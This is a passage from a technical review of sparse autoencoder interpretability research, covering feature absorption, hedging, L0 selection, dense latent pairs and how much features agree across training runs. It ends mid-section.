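The opposite outcome is possible if several children are active at once. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, study a family in which each child's direction is the parent's direction plus a separate component of length α. With k children active, coding each child separately uses k latents and leaves no error. Coding only the parent uses one latent and leaves a squared error of α²k. If each active latent costs λ, the parent alone is cheaper when

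λ ≥ α²k/(k − 1)

With α = 0.5, the threshold is 0.5 for two active children and approaches 0.25 for many. With one active child there is no threshold, because coding the child also takes one latent and leaves no error. Tokens that mention a dog rarely involve several breeds, so this exception is the usual case for breeds. (Zhang and colleagues call the parent-only outcome absorption, which reverses the usual meaning.)

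They also consider an honest arrangement, with a parent atom and a separate atom for what distinguishes each child. It never has the lowest loss of the three. It needs k + 1 latents to code k children without error, while a fully split dictionary needs only k. If the SAE drops some of the distinguishing atoms to save latents, one of the other two arrangements still has a lower loss.

The calculated threshold matched a numerical comparison of the two strategies to within 15% in all 30 synthetic settings, which mostly confirms the arithmetic. The evidence from training is weaker. TopK SAEs switched strategy close to the predicted point in 12 of 16 settings, and in the other four they kept a parent atom alongside atoms for the children.

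### What an optimal dictionary can contain

Dorrell analyses which pairs of latents can exist in a dictionary that minimises the L1 loss. The analysis uses ideal codes in place of an encoder and rules out a pair if some small change would lower the loss, because the dictionary is then not at a local minimum.

The resulting condition compares the angles between atoms with the activity of the latents. A latent's normalised activity is its activation divided by its average activation, minus 1, so it is −1 when the latent is off and averages zero over the data. For a chosen latent, each input on which it is off gives a point whose coordinates are the normalised activities of all the latents. The vector of negated cosines between the chosen latent's atom and all the atoms must lie in the convex hull of these points, meaning that it equals some weighted average of them.

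For two latents with activations h₁ and h₂ and an angle θ between their atoms, the condition for the first latent reduces to

min(h₂ when h₁ = 0) ≤ (1 − cos θ) × mean(h₂) ≤ max(h₂ when h₁ = 0)

and the second latent must meet the same condition with the roles reversed. The left-hand inequality can fail only if the two latents are never off together. The right-hand one rules out hierarchies, and we can derive it by letting a labrador latent (h₂) absorb a little of a dog latent (h₁).

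1. Lower the dog latent's activation by a small fraction ε of the labrador latent's activation. To keep the reconstruction unchanged, add ε times the dog atom to the labrador atom.
2. The labrador atom is now longer by a factor of about 1 + ε cos θ. Shortening it to length one raises the labrador latent's activations by the same factor. The average L1 norm has fallen by ε(1 − cos θ) × mean(h₂).
3. If the labrador latent is ever active while the dog latent is off, step 1 would make the dog latent negative, which is forbidden. To prevent this, raise the dog latent on every input by ε × max(h₂ when h₁ = 0), and subtract the same amount of the dog direction from the decoder's offset. This adds that amount to the L1 norm.

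The change lowers the loss whenever step 2 reduces it by more than step 3 increases it, so a local minimum must satisfy the right-hand inequality.

In a strict hierarchy, the labrador latent is active only when the dog latent is active. The maximum is then zero, and step 3 adds nothing to the objective. The inequality can hold only if cos θ = 1, which would make the two atoms identical. It therefore fails for any strict parent and child with distinct directions, even perpendicular ones.

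Independent features pass easily. For example, if the second latent is active on 1% of inputs with strength 1, its average is 0.01, so the middle term is at most 0.02. The maximum is 1 as long as the second latent is sometimes active without the first.

Mutually exclusive features pass for the same reason, since each reaches full strength while the other is off. Suppose 1% of inputs are labradors and 9% are other dogs. After absorption, the atoms have a cosine similarity of 0.71. The middle term is about 0.004 for the labrador latent and 0.026 for the dog latent, far below the latents' maxima of 1.41 and 1. For larger families of mutually exclusive features, Dorrell shows that perpendicular atoms always pass if all the latents are sometimes off together. Every arrangement of atoms passes if the whole family is off at least half the time.

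Splitting and absorption both turn a hierarchy into mutually exclusive categories. Splitting gives each breed a latent that includes the dog direction. Absorption does the same for some breeds and leaves a latent for "dog, but none of those breeds". Dorrell concludes that splitting is not evidence that a language model lacks a representation of the broad concept, because the L1 loss would split the concept even if the model represented it.

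The condition is necessary but not sufficient. The true pair of features satisfies it if even one labrador input in a thousand lacks the dog feature. But the earlier formula for the tilt still predicts almost complete absorption at λ = 0.01, because the lower L1 norm on the other 999 inputs can outweigh the error on that one.

### The test on GPT-2 small

Dorrell checked the condition on a public L1 SAE with 24,576 latents, trained on layer 8 of GPT-2 small using OpenWebText, a collection of web pages. About 3,700 latents were active on more than 0.5% of a sample of 65,024 tokens. Dorrell found no violations among the 14 million ordered pairs of these latents. Lowering the cut-off to 0.2% increased the totals to 8,800 latents and 77 million pairs, and there were still no violations.

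Violations appeared when the SAE ran on some activations unlike its training data. There were 146 on activations from layer 4, 22 from layer 6, three from layer 10, and none from layers 7 and 9. French and German Wikipedia and computer code also produced violations, but English Wikipedia did not. Switching to French text created a hierarchy because a latent that responds to foreign words in English text was active so widely that some grammatical latents were never active without it. On English text, nearly all the activity of those grammatical latents came when the foreign-word latent was off.

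The test can therefore detect strict hierarchies, and the SAE had none among its more common latents on familiar text. This agrees with the theory but only weakly supports it. A latent at the 0.5% cut-off is active on about 325 tokens. A parent latent that covered 97% of them would still miss about 10, and one ordinary activation among those 10 would be enough to pass the test. An imperfect encoder could easily produce that many misses by accident.

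The test also does not measure absorption. An SAE passes if it has absorbed every parent, and it also passes if its features are all independent. Many of the latents most likely to absorb a parent were also too rare to include. For example, a latent for the word "short" would probably fall below both cut-offs.

### With enough latents, every ray gets an atom

In the limit of a large dictionary, the L1 loss favors merging a parent with its child, as absorption does, over representing them separately. Suppose an input activates two different unit-length atoms with strengths a and b. By the triangle inequality, their weighted sum is shorter than a + b, so a new atom in that direction would give the same reconstruction with a smaller L1 norm. With enough latents, the loss can keep falling in this way until each input activates at most one.

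Dorrell shows that the best dictionary then has one atom for each ray of data, where a ray is a straight line outward from the decoder's offset. All inputs on the same ray can share an atom, and inputs within a distance λ of the offset need none. In a test with data arranged as a cross in two dimensions, a dictionary with 30 latents used only four of them, one for each arm.

In the dog example with fixed strengths, labradors lie on one ray and other dogs on another, so the absorbing dictionary is the best one at any size. With 100 true features, exactly two of which are active on each input with equal strength, there are 4,950 possible pairs, and the ideal wide dictionary has an atom for each pair and none for a single feature. If the strengths vary, each ratio between them gives a different ray, and splitting can continue until each input has its own atom, even though the data still satisfy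 x = Az with only 100 features.

Real SAEs are far from this limit. Dorrell can guarantee that every local minimum is a global one only when the number of latents reaches N(N + 1)/2 for N inputs, which is about 2 billion for the small GPT-2 sample. A more practical stopping rule is that if no input has a residual longer than λ at a local minimum, no extra latent can lower the loss. Real SAEs have far fewer latents than their data have rays, so the result shows where the L1 loss pushes as dictionaries grow, but not how far a given SAE has gone. A later section examines the prediction that parent features return in larger SAEs.

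### Changing the encoder or the loss

Since absorption lowers the loss, training an SAE more thoroughly won't remove it. The proposed remedies change either the encoder or the loss.

One change to the encoder is to tie the weights, so that each latent's encoder direction equals its atom. Absorption relies on the two being different, since the dog latent's atom is (1, 0) but its encoder direction has to be (1, −1) for it to stay off on labradors. With tied weights and no biases, the dog latent's output on a labrador is 1, the merged labrador atom adds (1, 1), and the reconstruction is (2, 1) instead of (1, 1). The dictionary of true features has no reconstruction error, so it has a lower loss unless the sparsity penalty is large.

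Tied weights removed absorption in toy L1 SAEs, both with four perpendicular features and with ten overlapping features in nine dimensions. Reconstruction was imperfect in the second case because a tied encoder can't adjust its directions to cancel interference. Tying the weights works only if the encoder is too simple to find the sparsest code, and it can fail with TopK. If only one latent may be active, the merged atom has the largest output on labradors (1.41 against 1), and the dog atom has the largest on other dogs (1 against 0.71). The absorbing dictionary then reconstructs everything perfectly, even with tied weights.

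Matching pursuit SAEs, which Costa, Fel and colleagues introduced in 2025, change the encoder in another way, by choosing latents one at a time. A child's atom then only has to describe what remains after the parent's contribution is subtracted. With the honest dictionary, two steps reproduce a labrador exactly. But if the dictionary contains the merged atom, the encoder picks it first and stops, because that atom reproduces the labrador by itself. So the encoder can use an honest dictionary if it has one, but it doesn't make training more likely to produce one.

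*Tree SAE* (2026) reports that a matching pursuit SAE learned the hierarchy in a toy dataset with correlations within and between levels, while other designs could not fully reconstruct the data. On Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's larger benchmark, however, matching pursuit recovered the true features poorly.

Matryoshka SAEs (Bussmann, Nabeshima et al., 2025) change the loss. Their latents form nested groups, each containing all the smaller ones, and each group must reconstruct the input using only its own latents. Training minimises the sum of the groups' reconstruction errors.

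Suppose the smallest group has room for the dog latent but not the labrador latent. On a labrador, that group's squared error is 2 if the dog latent is off and 1 if it is on. This difference outweighs the 0.59λ that absorption saves, unless λ is nearly as large as the features' strengths. The dog latent therefore stays on, and the labrador latent in the larger group only has to add the labrador direction.

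The protection depends on the parent and child being in different groups. If both fit into the smallest group, absorption still lowers the training loss. Separating them also has a drawback, because the smallest group then has to approximate labradors without a labrador atom. If 10% of dogs are labradors, its best single atom tilts about 6 degrees from the dog direction towards the labrador direction. This tilt is a mild case of hedging, which the next section covers.

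*Tree SAE* reports that a Matryoshka SAE learned the correct parent and child features in a toy dataset with known hierarchies, but was among the designs that fell short on the toy dataset with more correlations. On Gemma 2 2B, *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) summarises benchmark results in which Matryoshka SAEs had substantially less absorption and splitting than other designs, with competitive reconstruction. The nested loss also seems to do little harm when there is no hierarchy. In Tang and colleagues' test with 1,000 independent features, the Matryoshka SAE recovered 83.7% of them, compared with 84.9% for TopK.

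An SAE that shows less absorption on a benchmark may still have partial absorption. Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, measure complete and partial absorption separately in SAEs trained on images. They measure complete absorption by checking how often a parent latent is active when its child is. They measure partial, or "soft", absorption by checking whether the parent's activation rises or falls as the activation of its most active child rises. The parent latent at 0.22 in the toy model would pass the first check even though its activation is the wrong strength. Both forms systematically damaged the learned hierarchies across the SAE designs they compared.

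## Correlated features, dense features and the wrong sparsity level

Parent and child features are an extreme case of correlation. Milder correlation does little harm when an SAE has a latent for every feature and allows enough latents to be active at once. Otherwise, correlation distorts the atoms the SAE learns. The same problem occurs in ordinary regression.

### What a missing latent does to the others

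Suppose an outcome y equals β₁z₁ + β₂z₂ plus noise, and a researcher regresses y on z₁ alone. With plenty of data, the estimated coefficient is not β₁ but

β₁ + β₂ × Cov(z₁, z₂) / Var(z₁)

If people with rich parents stay in school longer, a regression of income on schooling that leaves out parental wealth will include some of the effect of wealth in its estimate for schooling. Statisticians call this omitted-variable bias. More data doesn't reduce it, but it vanishes if schooling and parental wealth are uncorrelated.

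The same thing happens in an SAE with one latent and two perpendicular features. Let feature 1 be active on 40% of inputs, feature 2 on 20% and both together on 15%, always with strength 1. Feature 1 then has variance 0.24, and its covariance with feature 2 is 0.07. If the latent's activation is exactly z₁, the best atom is the slope from regressing x on z₁, with the decoder's offset as the intercept. This slope is a₁ + (0.07/0.24)a₂ ≈ a₁ + 0.29a₂, which has a cosine similarity of 0.96 with feature 1.

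Training also adjusts the encoder, so the latent's activation can mix the features too. Without a ReLU, the best single latent follows the direction of greatest variance in the data, which is 30 degrees from feature 1, a cosine of about 0.87. If the covariance were zero, that direction would be feature 1.

A ReLU latent can copy this linear solution because both features have positive weights and no input gives a negative dot product. But the latent is then active on inputs that contain only feature 2. With a strong enough sparsity penalty, the loss can be lower if the latent stays off on those inputs. If it then responds only to feature 1, the regression formula applies and the cosine is 0.96 again.

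In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) gave this mixing its name and tested it with single-latent SAEs. They used two perpendicular features, with feature 1 active on 25% of inputs.

| Relation | Feature 2 active when feature 1 is on | Feature 2 active when feature 1 is off | What the latent learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 20% | 20% | Feature 1 |
| Parent and child | 20% | 0% | Feature 1 plus about a quarter as much of feature 2 |
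| Positive correlation | 20% | 10% | Feature 1 plus some of feature 2, or feature 1 alone with a strong L1 penalty |
| Negative correlation | 10% | 20% | Feature 1 minus some of feature 2 |

The greatest-variance calculation also gives a quarter for the parent and child. In the independent case, the offset absorbed the average contribution of feature 2.

A stronger penalty helped only when the features were positively correlated, because only then does mixing in the other feature activate the latent on extra inputs. A child feature never appears without its parent, so mixing it into the parent's latent adds no activations. With negative correlation, mixing subtracts the other feature, which can't switch the latent on. Even where the penalty helped, the atom should still be tilted by about 6 degrees or more according to the regression argument, so it may have been only nearly correct. With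 two latents, the SAEs recovered both correlated features perfectly, even under the weak penalty.

### Telling hedging from absorption

Both hedging and absorption can affect a dog latent when labradors are in the data, but they leave different marks on it.

| | Absorption | Hedging |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Sparsity penalty or limit | Reconstruction error |
| Relation between features | Hierarchy, or nearly so | Any correlation |
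| Latents | One for each feature | None for one of the features |
| Dog latent's encoder direction | Contains a negative amount of "labrador" | Contains a positive amount of "labrador" |
| Dog latent's atom | Correct | Contains some "labrador" |
| Effect of a larger SAE | Usually worse | Usually better |

Chanin and colleagues used the difference in the atoms to look for hedging in Gemma 2 2B. They added 64 latents to a trained SAE, then trained the original and the enlarged version on the same additional 250 million tokens. If an old atom had contained part of a missing feature, it should lose that part once the feature has its own latent. They measured how much of the change in the old atoms lay in the space spanned by the new ones, and subtracted the amount expected for random directions.

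This measure was highest for SAEs with 4,096 latents or fewer. It fell as the SAEs grew but was still above zero at 65,536 latents. In one case, a new latent for stylesheets in web pages took the most from an old latent for "rel", an HTML attribute often used to link to stylesheets. Random directions are a lenient baseline because learned atoms tend to lie where activations vary most, so even unrelated drift in the old atoms could overlap with them more than expected by chance.

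Matryoshka SAEs reduce absorption, but each of their small groups of latents acts as a narrow SAE, which causes hedging. Absorption and hedging change the parent feature's encoder direction in opposite ways, so Chanin and colleagues tried to cancel them by giving the small groups less weight in the loss. In a toy model with one parent feature and three equally common child features, a weight of 0.25 gave a nearly perfect SAE. When the children differed in frequency, no single weight worked for all of them. On Gemma, making each group's weight about 0.75 times that of the next larger group improved several benchmark scores, though not all.

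### Too few active latents, or too many

An SAE can have a latent for every feature and still allow too few latents to be active at once. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) demonstrated this with five perpendicular features, each active on 40% of inputs, so the true L0 was 2. One feature had a correlation of 0.4 with each of the other four. A BatchTopK SAE with an L0 of 2 recovered all five.

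Another SAE started at the correct dictionary but with its L0 set to 1.8, and training moved it away from that dictionary. The latents for the other four features each took on some of the shared feature but none of each other's features. The amount was negative when the correlations were negative, and no features mixed when there was no correlation.

A small calculation shows why minimising reconstruction error favours mixing features. Suppose two independent features are each active on a third of inputs with strength 1, and only one latent can be active at a time. With the true atoms, the SAE misses one feature whenever both are present, so the average squared error is 1/9, or 0.111. Tilting each atom 13 degrees towards the other lowers it to 0.085. For small tilts, the decrease in error on inputs with both features is proportional to the tilt, while the increase on inputs with only one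 is proportional to its square.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso prove that this holds for any number of perpendicular features in a TopK SAE whose encoder and decoder share weights. If some inputs have more active features than the SAE has active latents, the true dictionary is not even a local minimum of the reconstruction error.

The proof leaves out biases and offsets, and without them the mixing is always positive, even for independent or negatively correlated features. In the experiments, the sign of the mixing instead followed the correlation, probably because those SAEs had an offset. An offset can absorb the average contribution of a missing feature, as an intercept does in regression, which leaves only the covariance to distort the atoms.

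A larger test used 50 features in 100 dimensions, with random correlations and a true L0 of 11. When the SAE's L0 was 5, every latent was a mixture of features. The trained SAE had a squared error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for the true dictionary restricted to the same L0. Researchers often compare SAE designs by plotting reconstruction error against L0, and the correct dictionary would rank below the wrong one on such a plot.

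With an L0 of 18, many latents were correct but others were mixtures. With so many active latents, both the true dictionary and wrong ones could reconstruct every input, so reconstruction error could not distinguish them. Training that began at an L0 of 20 and gradually moved to 11 still found the correct features, but training that began at 2 never fully recovered. Starting too low therefore seems worse than starting too high.

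### Searching for the right L0

If many latents contain part of the same feature, their atoms become more similar. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso therefore train SAEs at a range of L0 values and compare the average absolute cosine similarity between pairs of atoms. In the 50-feature test, this average was lowest at the true L0 of 11. With only 25 latents, it was lowest near 7.6, which is how many of the 25 most common features are active on average. So the right L0 depends on both the data and the size of the SAE.

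They then trained BatchTopK SAEs with 32,768 latents on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. The Llama curve had a clear minimum. The curve for an early Gemma layer was nearly flat over a wide range, but both curves rose steeply once L0 fell below about 200. Scores on more than 100 classification tasks also peaked at an L0 of around 200. Most public SAEs they surveyed had an L0 below 100.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge that the average cosine is better at ruling out a very low L0 than at choosing an exact value. Their justification for it also assumes that the true features are perpendicular. If related concepts have similar directions, the correct dictionary might not have the lowest average cosine. There may also be no single correct L0. At an L0 of 750, some Gemma latents appeared cleaner than at 200 while others appeared more mixed, which suggests that the limit was too low for some and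 too high for others.

An L0 of 200 would also make exact codes hard to recover. Gemma 2 2B has 2,304 dimensions, so for a random dictionary with 32,768 atoms, Wainwright's threshold allows the lasso to identify about 105 active features. If 200 are active, the lasso would usually get the support wrong even with the true dictionary. An L0 low enough for reliable codes might therefore be too low for learning correct atoms.

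### Comparing SAE designs on known features

The July 2026 paper *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* compares L1 and TopK SAEs on a small network that compresses 32 features into 8 dimensions. The network represented 22 of them well and dropped the rest. Each SAE had 128 latents, and the cut-off for recovery was an absolute cosine similarity of 0.90. The results are averages over three runs.

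| SAE | Active latents | Reconstruction error | Share of the 22 features recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 4.0 | 0.0106 | 1.00 |
| TopK | 6.0 | 0.0017 | 0.53 |
| TopK | 9.0 | 0.0006 | 0.23 |
| TopK | 12.9 | 0.0003 | 0.11 |
| L1 | 4.4 | 0.0143 | 0.77 |
| L1 | 7.9 | 0.0052 | 0.27 |
| L1 | 10.7 | 0.0033 | 0.23 |
| L1 | 14.7 | 0.0031 | 0.15 |

For both designs, recovery fell as reconstruction improved. Each feature was active on 5% of inputs, so an average input had 1.6 active features, and every SAE in the table had a higher L0 than that. In 8 dimensions, 128 random atoms would match about 11% of features, so the TopK SAE with the lowest error did no better than random.

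The perfect score at an L0 of 4 also slightly overstates recovery. The network stored some features in exactly opposite directions, and the score uses the absolute cosine, so one atom can count as a match for both. In two of the 22 cases, the matching atom never activated when its feature was present because it pointed in the opposite direction.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso built their much larger benchmark, SynthSAEBench, to include the complications that most synthetic tests leave out. About two-thirds of its 16,384 features belong to hierarchies, and siblings never occur together. Features are also correlated and range from common to rare, and an average of 34 are active at once. The SAEs have only 4,096 latents, so some hedging is almost inevitable.

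They trained five designs at L0 values from 15 to 45, with five runs at each. Matryoshka SAEs had the best F1 and MCC despite poor reconstruction. JumpReLU and BatchTopK performed about equally well. When the strength of each feature varied widely, ordinary L1 SAEs had the best MCC, so the advantage of newer designs depends on the data. Stronger correlations raised the explained variance and slightly lowered F1, as expected from hedging. A higher L0 raised recall and lowered precision.

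This ranking may not carry over to real models, but the benchmark can also show whether other tests give higher scores to SAEs with correct features. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) does this with 35 trained SAEs, three deliberately damaged ones and an oracle that has the 4,096 most common true directions and their exact activations. A good test should rank the oracle first and the damaged SAEs last.

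### Dense features and opposed pairs

Some latents are active on a large share of tokens, which seems to defeat the purpose of a sparse code. Gao and colleagues noticed that the densest latents in GPT-2 small often included pairs with nearly opposite atoms. They suspected an optimisation failure in which one latent cancelled the other's spurious activations.

In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) tested whether dense latents come from SAE training or from the model. They took a late layer of Gemma 2 2B, removed from its activations the space spanned by latents active on more than 10% of tokens, and trained a new SAE on what remained. The new SAE learned almost no dense latents. Removing the space spanned by an equal number of sparser latents didn't have this effect. The dense signal is therefore in the model's activations, although this doesn't prove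 that each dense latent is a separate feature.

Most latents active on more than 30% of tokens had a partner with nearly opposite encoder and decoder directions. Some pairs tracked position in a sentence or paragraph, and one was closely related to the model's uncertainty about the next token. These quantities matter on almost every token, so there is no reason to expect them to be sparse.

Other pairs seemed to change meaning with the text. The two latents of one pair were active on facts about a casino and on the search for a buyer in one passage, and on healthcare and a press conference in another. When Sun and colleagues steered the model along such directions, it wrote more about the matching topic in that passage. A language model judge rated 2–5% of the results unclear when given examples from the same passage, but 53–80% when given examples from elsewhere. Such a direction may be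 real and useful to the model without representing a fixed concept.

Dorrell proves that an L1 penalty can produce a pair of latents with opposite atoms even when there is only one feature. For data that vary along a single line, the best code never needs more than two latents. When the penalty is small, one latent is enough if the feature is at its minimum on more than half of the inputs; otherwise the code needs two, with opposite atoms.

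The decoder's offset causes this. When reconstruction is nearly perfect, the L1 penalty on an input is its distance from the offset, so the average penalty is lowest when the offset is the median of the data. If a feature is off on most inputs, the median is zero, and one latent can cover every value above it. For a denser feature, the median lies inside its range, so one latent has to cover the values above the median and another the values below.

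Suppose a feature is absent on 20% of inputs and otherwise has a strength spread evenly between 0 and 1. With one latent, the average L1 norm is 0.40. Moving the offset to the median, 0.375, and using one latent for strengths above it and another for strengths below it lowers the average to about 0.29. Each latent is active on half of the inputs, which matches the finding that dense latents are rarely active on more than 50% of tokens. Neither latent alone measures the feature, but subtracting the second activation from the first and adding the offset recovers it.

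The proof doesn't fully explain the pairs in Gemma, because Sun and colleagues studied JumpReLU and TopK SAEs, which have no L1 penalty. A similar argument may still apply, since an offset inside the range lets an SAE ignore small deviations on both sides. Dorrell also notes that the pairs disappear in SAEs that allow negative activations, which supports treating an opposed pair as one signed variable that a non-negative code has split in two.

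### Correlation between neighbouring inputs

Features can also be correlated across inputs. Vision models give each small patch of an image its own activation vector, and a patch of grass usually has more grass beside it. An ordinary SAE codes each patch separately, so shuffling the patches leaves its loss unchanged. Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues (2026), in *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts*, argue that treating patches as independent is why SAEs often divide one object among several latents, or leave holes in the region where a latent should be active.

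The proposed alternative, Spatial-SAE, splits each patch's code into a smooth part, where the loss penalises differences between neighbouring patches, and a part for local details such as edges. On synthetic data, it recovered known concepts better in 288 of 300 settings. On DINOv2, a vision model from Meta, its latents covered whole regions more consistently and matched labelled concepts better. Reconstruction got worse, mainly in fine detail.

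The synthetic data were built from the same two kinds of component that Spatial-SAE assumes, so the comparison favours it. The DINOv2 results are better evidence that ignoring neighbours contributes to fragmentation. They can't establish that the smoother latents are the model's true features, because a penalty on differences between neighbours would produce smoother latents whether or not they were.

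## Why two training runs find different features

SAE training starts from random weights. If it always recovered a unique true dictionary, two runs with different starting weights would end with the same atoms, apart from their order.

### What agreement can show

If an atom in one run is more than 45 degrees from every atom in the other run (a cosine similarity below about 0.7), then it and an atom from the other run can't both be within 22 degrees of the same true feature. Either the other run missed the feature this atom represents, or the atom doesn't correspond to a feature.

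Agreement between runs proves much less than disagreement, because runs can share a bias. Absorption lowers the L1 loss whatever the starting weights are, so every run may learn the same merged "labrador" atom. Runs can also share a random seed. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, report learning from Google DeepMind that every SAE in the Gemma Scope collection started from the same one. They think this probably helped another team match features between SAEs on adjacent layers.

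Two runs can also disagree when both have found the true features. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, trained SAEs with 160 latents on synthetic data with 80 features. The latents that best matched the true features had an average similarity of 0.95 to them, but the average similarity between runs was only 0.77. The first average includes only the best latent for each feature, whereas the second also includes the 80 spare latents, which can differ between runs.

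### Two measurements that seem to conflict

Paulo and Belrose trained two TopK SAEs with 32,768 latents on the output of a feedforward block in Pythia 160M. Both runs used the same 8 billion tokens in the same order, so only the starting weights differed. Paulo and Belrose then paired the latents one to one, once by encoder direction and once by atom. They used the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the pairing with the highest total similarity. A latent counted as shared if it had the same partner in both pairings, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

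Paulo and Belrose trained two SAEs on Pythia and found that only 42% of the latents were shared. For SAEs with 131,072 latents trained on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%. When they trained seven more SAEs on Pythia, about 35% of the latents in a typical run still had no match in any of the other eight.

Many unmatched latents were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted its activity with a score of 0.865 out of 1. Its similarity to its partner in the other run was only 0.10. A clear description is therefore not evidence that another run would find the same latent.

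Song and colleagues were more optimistic. They computed the dictionary MCC between two runs, an average over all matched pairs of atoms. For TopK SAEs, the MCC was 0.82 on Pythia 160M with 16,384 latents and 0.79 on Gemma 2 2B with 65,536.

The results conflict partly because one is an average similarity and the other is a share of latents. In the Pythia experiment, 83% of the pairs had a similarity above 0.58. Judging from the reported counts, those pairs averaged about 0.91 and the rest about 0.34. An average of 0.82 is therefore possible even if one latent in six has no close counterpart. Another reason is that Paulo and Belrose's test is stricter, since it also requires the encoder directions to match. The pairing method matters little, because they got nearly the same result when they matched each latent to its nearest neighbour.

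The SAEs also differed. Paulo and Belrose found that overlap between runs fell as they added latents or raised k. On Pythia, Song and colleagues used half as many latents, tried values of k from 20 to 640, and reported k = 20, which gave the highest agreement. They trained their SAEs on far fewer tokens, which should have lowered agreement, and on activations from a different part of the model.

Feature frequency helps explain the effect of width. Song and colleagues found an average similarity of 0.51 for latents active at most 2.4 times per million tokens and 0.96 for those active more than 26,700 times. In their synthetic data, a group of features twice as common as another received about 2.6 times as many atoms. If a wider SAE uses its extra latents for rarer features, its average similarity can fall even though its common latents are as reproducible as before.

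### Stable designs and shared mistakes

The two papers also report conflicting results for L1 SAEs. Paulo and Belrose found them more stable than TopK SAEs, but Song and colleagues measured an agreement of only 0.47 for L1 SAEs on Pythia. Many latents in Song and colleagues' L1 SAEs were almost never active, which lowered the average agreement.

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026), Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues compared L1 and TopK SAEs on GPT-2, with an added loss that revives dead latents. Their results support Paulo and Belrose. Each SAE had 16,384 latents, about 60 of them active per token. In the L1 SAE, 81% of the latents reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, compared with 52% for TopK. But the L1 SAE explained less of the variance, 83% compared with 89% for TopK.

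Song and colleagues suggest using agreement between runs to choose k. In a synthetic test with 8 active features, recovery was best at k = 8 and fell faster below that value than above it. They warn that high agreement combined with poor reconstruction may mean that k is too low and all the runs are missing the same features.

That warning may apply to their own SAEs. The best L0 on Pythia was the lowest they tried, and on Gemma 2 2B it was 80. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found signs that Gemma SAEs mix features when L0 is below about 200. An SAE chosen for its consistency could therefore mix the same features in every training run.

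### Features that share a plane

Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 TopK SAEs that differed only in their starting weights. On average, a latent reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. About 10% of latents were unstable, meaning they reappeared in at most 5% of runs. Increasing the training data to 10 billion tokens reduced this share only to about 8%.

The unstable atoms changed from run to run, but they spanned much the same space. To see how this could happen, Gerasimov and colleagues built a dataset with 100 features in 32 dimensions, with 20 of the features lying in a single plane. TopK SAEs recovered the other 80 features almost perfectly, while latents for the 20 reappeared in only about a quarter of the runs.

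The theory predicts this failure because any three atoms in a plane are linearly dependent, so sparse codes are no longer unique and Hillar and Sommer's theorem doesn't apply. The circle of weekdays in language models poses a similar problem, since an SAE can cover it with many different sets of atoms. But the unstable atoms in GPT-2 are much less confined than those in the synthetic test. The effective dimension of GPT-2's unstable atoms was about 60% of the full space, compared with 80% for its stable ones. Gerasimov and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't shown that every unstable latent arises this way.

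The stability of latents across training runs helps distinguish a trained model from a random one, which interpretability scores can fail to do. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, they found far fewer stable latents than with the trained model, but many latents still received high interpretability scores.

Low reconstruction error cannot replace this test either. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compares SAEs trained on small amounts of data from Gemma 2 2B with one trained on 500 million tokens. For BatchTopK, the share of closely matching latents was 2% after 5 million tokens and 29% after 50 million, although reconstruction was already close to that of the full run. The paper proves that the dictionaries converge as the data grow if the loss has a unique best dictionary and training finds it,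 but both conditions are in doubt.

Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE's features are a useful way to divide up activations, not a complete list of what the model uses. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, similarly recommends presenting the features as one valid approximation and reporting how stable they are across seeds.

### One dictionary, two codes

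Two runs can agree on the dictionary and still disagree about which features are active. The definition of identifiability from Nelson and colleagues therefore covers both. Their exact condition, near-identifiability, requires any two runs on unlimited data to satisfy

‖f(x) − Πf′(x)‖ ≤ ε_z and ‖D − D′Πᵀ‖ ≤ ε_D

for almost every input x. Here f and f′ are the encoders, D and D′ are the dictionaries, and Π reorders the latents and may flip their signs. The same Π must work for all inputs. Any two SAEs on bounded data satisfy the definition if the tolerances ε_z and ε_D are large enough, so it is informative only when they are small.

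A two-dimensional example illustrates the construction used in the theorem about ambiguous codes. Suppose a dictionary contains the atoms (1, 0), (0, 1), (0.89, 0.45) and (0.45, 0.89). The input (1, 1) is the sum of the first two atoms, but it is also about 0.75 times the third plus 0.75 times the fourth. Both codes have two active latents and no error, so a TopK SAE with k = 2 has the same loss for either. Two runs could therefore learn this same dictionary and assign different features to the same input. An L1 penalty would favour the second code, whose L1 norm is about 1.49 instead of 2, but the first could still be the true one.

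### Checking only the supports that occur

The restricted isometry property rules out such ambiguity, but checking it for every group of 2k atoms is infeasible. Nelson and colleagues check only the groups that occur in the data. For two independent inputs, let S contain every atom active on at least one of them. The dictionary satisfies the approximate restricted isometry property if, for almost every such pair, applying it to any code that uses only atoms in S changes the code's squared length by at most a fraction δ. The theorem requires δ < 1.

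The earlier uniqueness proof still works for codes that occur in the data, because the difference between any two such codes uses only atoms in S. In the example above, the property can hold if all inputs use the first two atoms, but it fails if some inputs use the first two and others use the last two.

To measure how well a dictionary meets the condition, Nelson and colleagues add up the squared cosines between different atoms in S and divide by the number of atoms in S. For speed, they take S to be the atoms with the 2k strongest encoder outputs on a single input. With k = 40, random atoms in 768 dimensions should score about 0.10. A TopK SAE on Pythia 160M scored 0.18, and a penalty on this quantity lowered their own design's score to 0.11.

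The average can be low even when the property is violated. Two identical atoms among the 80 in S break the property completely, because they cancel when their activations are equal and opposite, but they add only 0.025 to the score.

### When two runs must agree

The positive theorem concerns two SAEs trained on the same distribution, each of which must meet these conditions:

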